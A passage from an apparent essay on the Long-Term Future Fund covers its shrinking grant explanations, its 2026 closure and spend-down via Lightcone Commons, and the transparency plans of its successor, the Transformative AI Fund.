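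Managers said they made reports optional for privacy, and there is no reason to doubt that public reports had kept some people from applying. But privacy cannot explain why explanations were shorter in November 2019, when reports were still standard, or why some were short even though the recipients had agreed to publicity. EA Funds could test how much privacy mattered by counting the share of grantees who opted out each year and comparing the length of the remaining explanations. If few people opted out and the remaining explanations still got shorter, workload was the main cause.

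### The fund's last years and its successor

In August 2023 EA Funds announced that Asya Bergal would step down as chair. She had joined Open Philanthropy's staff, and the two organisations wanted more distance between them. EA Funds hoped this would make small projects less dependent on a single funder and people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. At the time, EA Funds thought the Long-Term Future Fund should ideally spend $1 million a month, but expected only about $700,000 from individual donors over the next six months.

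The shortage seems to have eased. In a later advertisement for a full-time chair, the Long-Term Future Fund reported distributing more than $10 million in the previous year. It was still supporting independent researchers. *A qualitative case for LTFF* argued that $1 million would pay for about 10 years of one person's work, divided between independent research and helping people change careers. That is $100,000 a year, compared with the $30,000 that several researchers received in 2019 for a year's work or more.

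The fund closed in 2026, and its closure and successor were announced on 11 August (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). By then it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million (Lundin, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). The new committee made 54 grants in its first four rounds, worth $1.85 million, or about 5% of the $35 million.

Caleb Parikh, the fund's last head, explained why it was closing in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), posted under the username calebp. He wrote that other funders now made many grants of the kind the fund had pioneered, and that its managers had other work they considered more valuable. He added that grants to individuals were among those that created the most legal risk for CEA, which houses EA Funds again. These grants took so much time that he had begun to limit what he would consider.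 He did not list hostile comments as a reason, although they could hardly have been a recent problem by 2026.

Parikh and his colleagues planned to give about $0.9 million of the remaining money to the successor and distribute about $2.8 million themselves. Part of this would go through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka had just started. It works in three steps:

1. Evaluators rank the projects that have applied.
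2. Each funder decides which evaluators to follow, and how much weight to give each of them.
3. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the amount each is giving away.

If one funder is giving away $10 million and another $5 million, and both want to support a researcher who needs $30,000, the first pays $20,000 and the second $10,000. Habryka wrote in *Lightcone Commons* that funders can join or leave at any time without committing money in advance. Funders state which judges they trust, whereas donors to the old fund had to accept the whole committee. Individuals can apply, and the platform has imported most of the fund's open applications. Personal ties are still a problem. Lightcone waived its fees on the fund's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, but a commenter pointed out that friendships and former jobs can bias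 decisions more than fees do.

The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team led by Lowe Lundin, who previously ran an AI grant programme at another foundation. Parikh advises it. According to Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund*, the fund has a similar remit but a different team, and Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated it. The fund makes grants to individuals as well as organisations, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. An independent alignment researcher can therefore still apply, without an introduction and at any time of year. However, Lundin argues that the field has plenty of programmes for developing people and too few organisations to employ them. A newcomer planning a new project fits that emphasis better than someone seeking a fourth year of funding to do mathematics alone.

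Lundin has promised to be "transparent by default". The new fund will list its public grants in a database and publish regular reports, quarterly at first, with totals by subject and size and explanations of selected grants. Private grants will not appear in the database but will count towards the totals, as the donor proposed in 2021. Explaining only some grants also keeps the work manageable. If the new fund made 263 grants a year and spent two hours explaining every tenth one, the explanations would take about 52 hours. Donors would learn most if the team chose those grants at random, since managers who pick their own examples will be tempted to leave out the embarrassing ones.

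The first report is due before the end of 2026. Parikh thinks people who spend most of their time on research or running organisations judge grants better than full-time grantmakers do, so the new team may make worse decisions because it works differently. But its members will have paid time to write, which Habryka lacked. Strangers can still be rude and applicants still have reasons for privacy. If the new reports are detailed and on time despite this, that will strengthen the case that the old fund's managers mainly needed more time.
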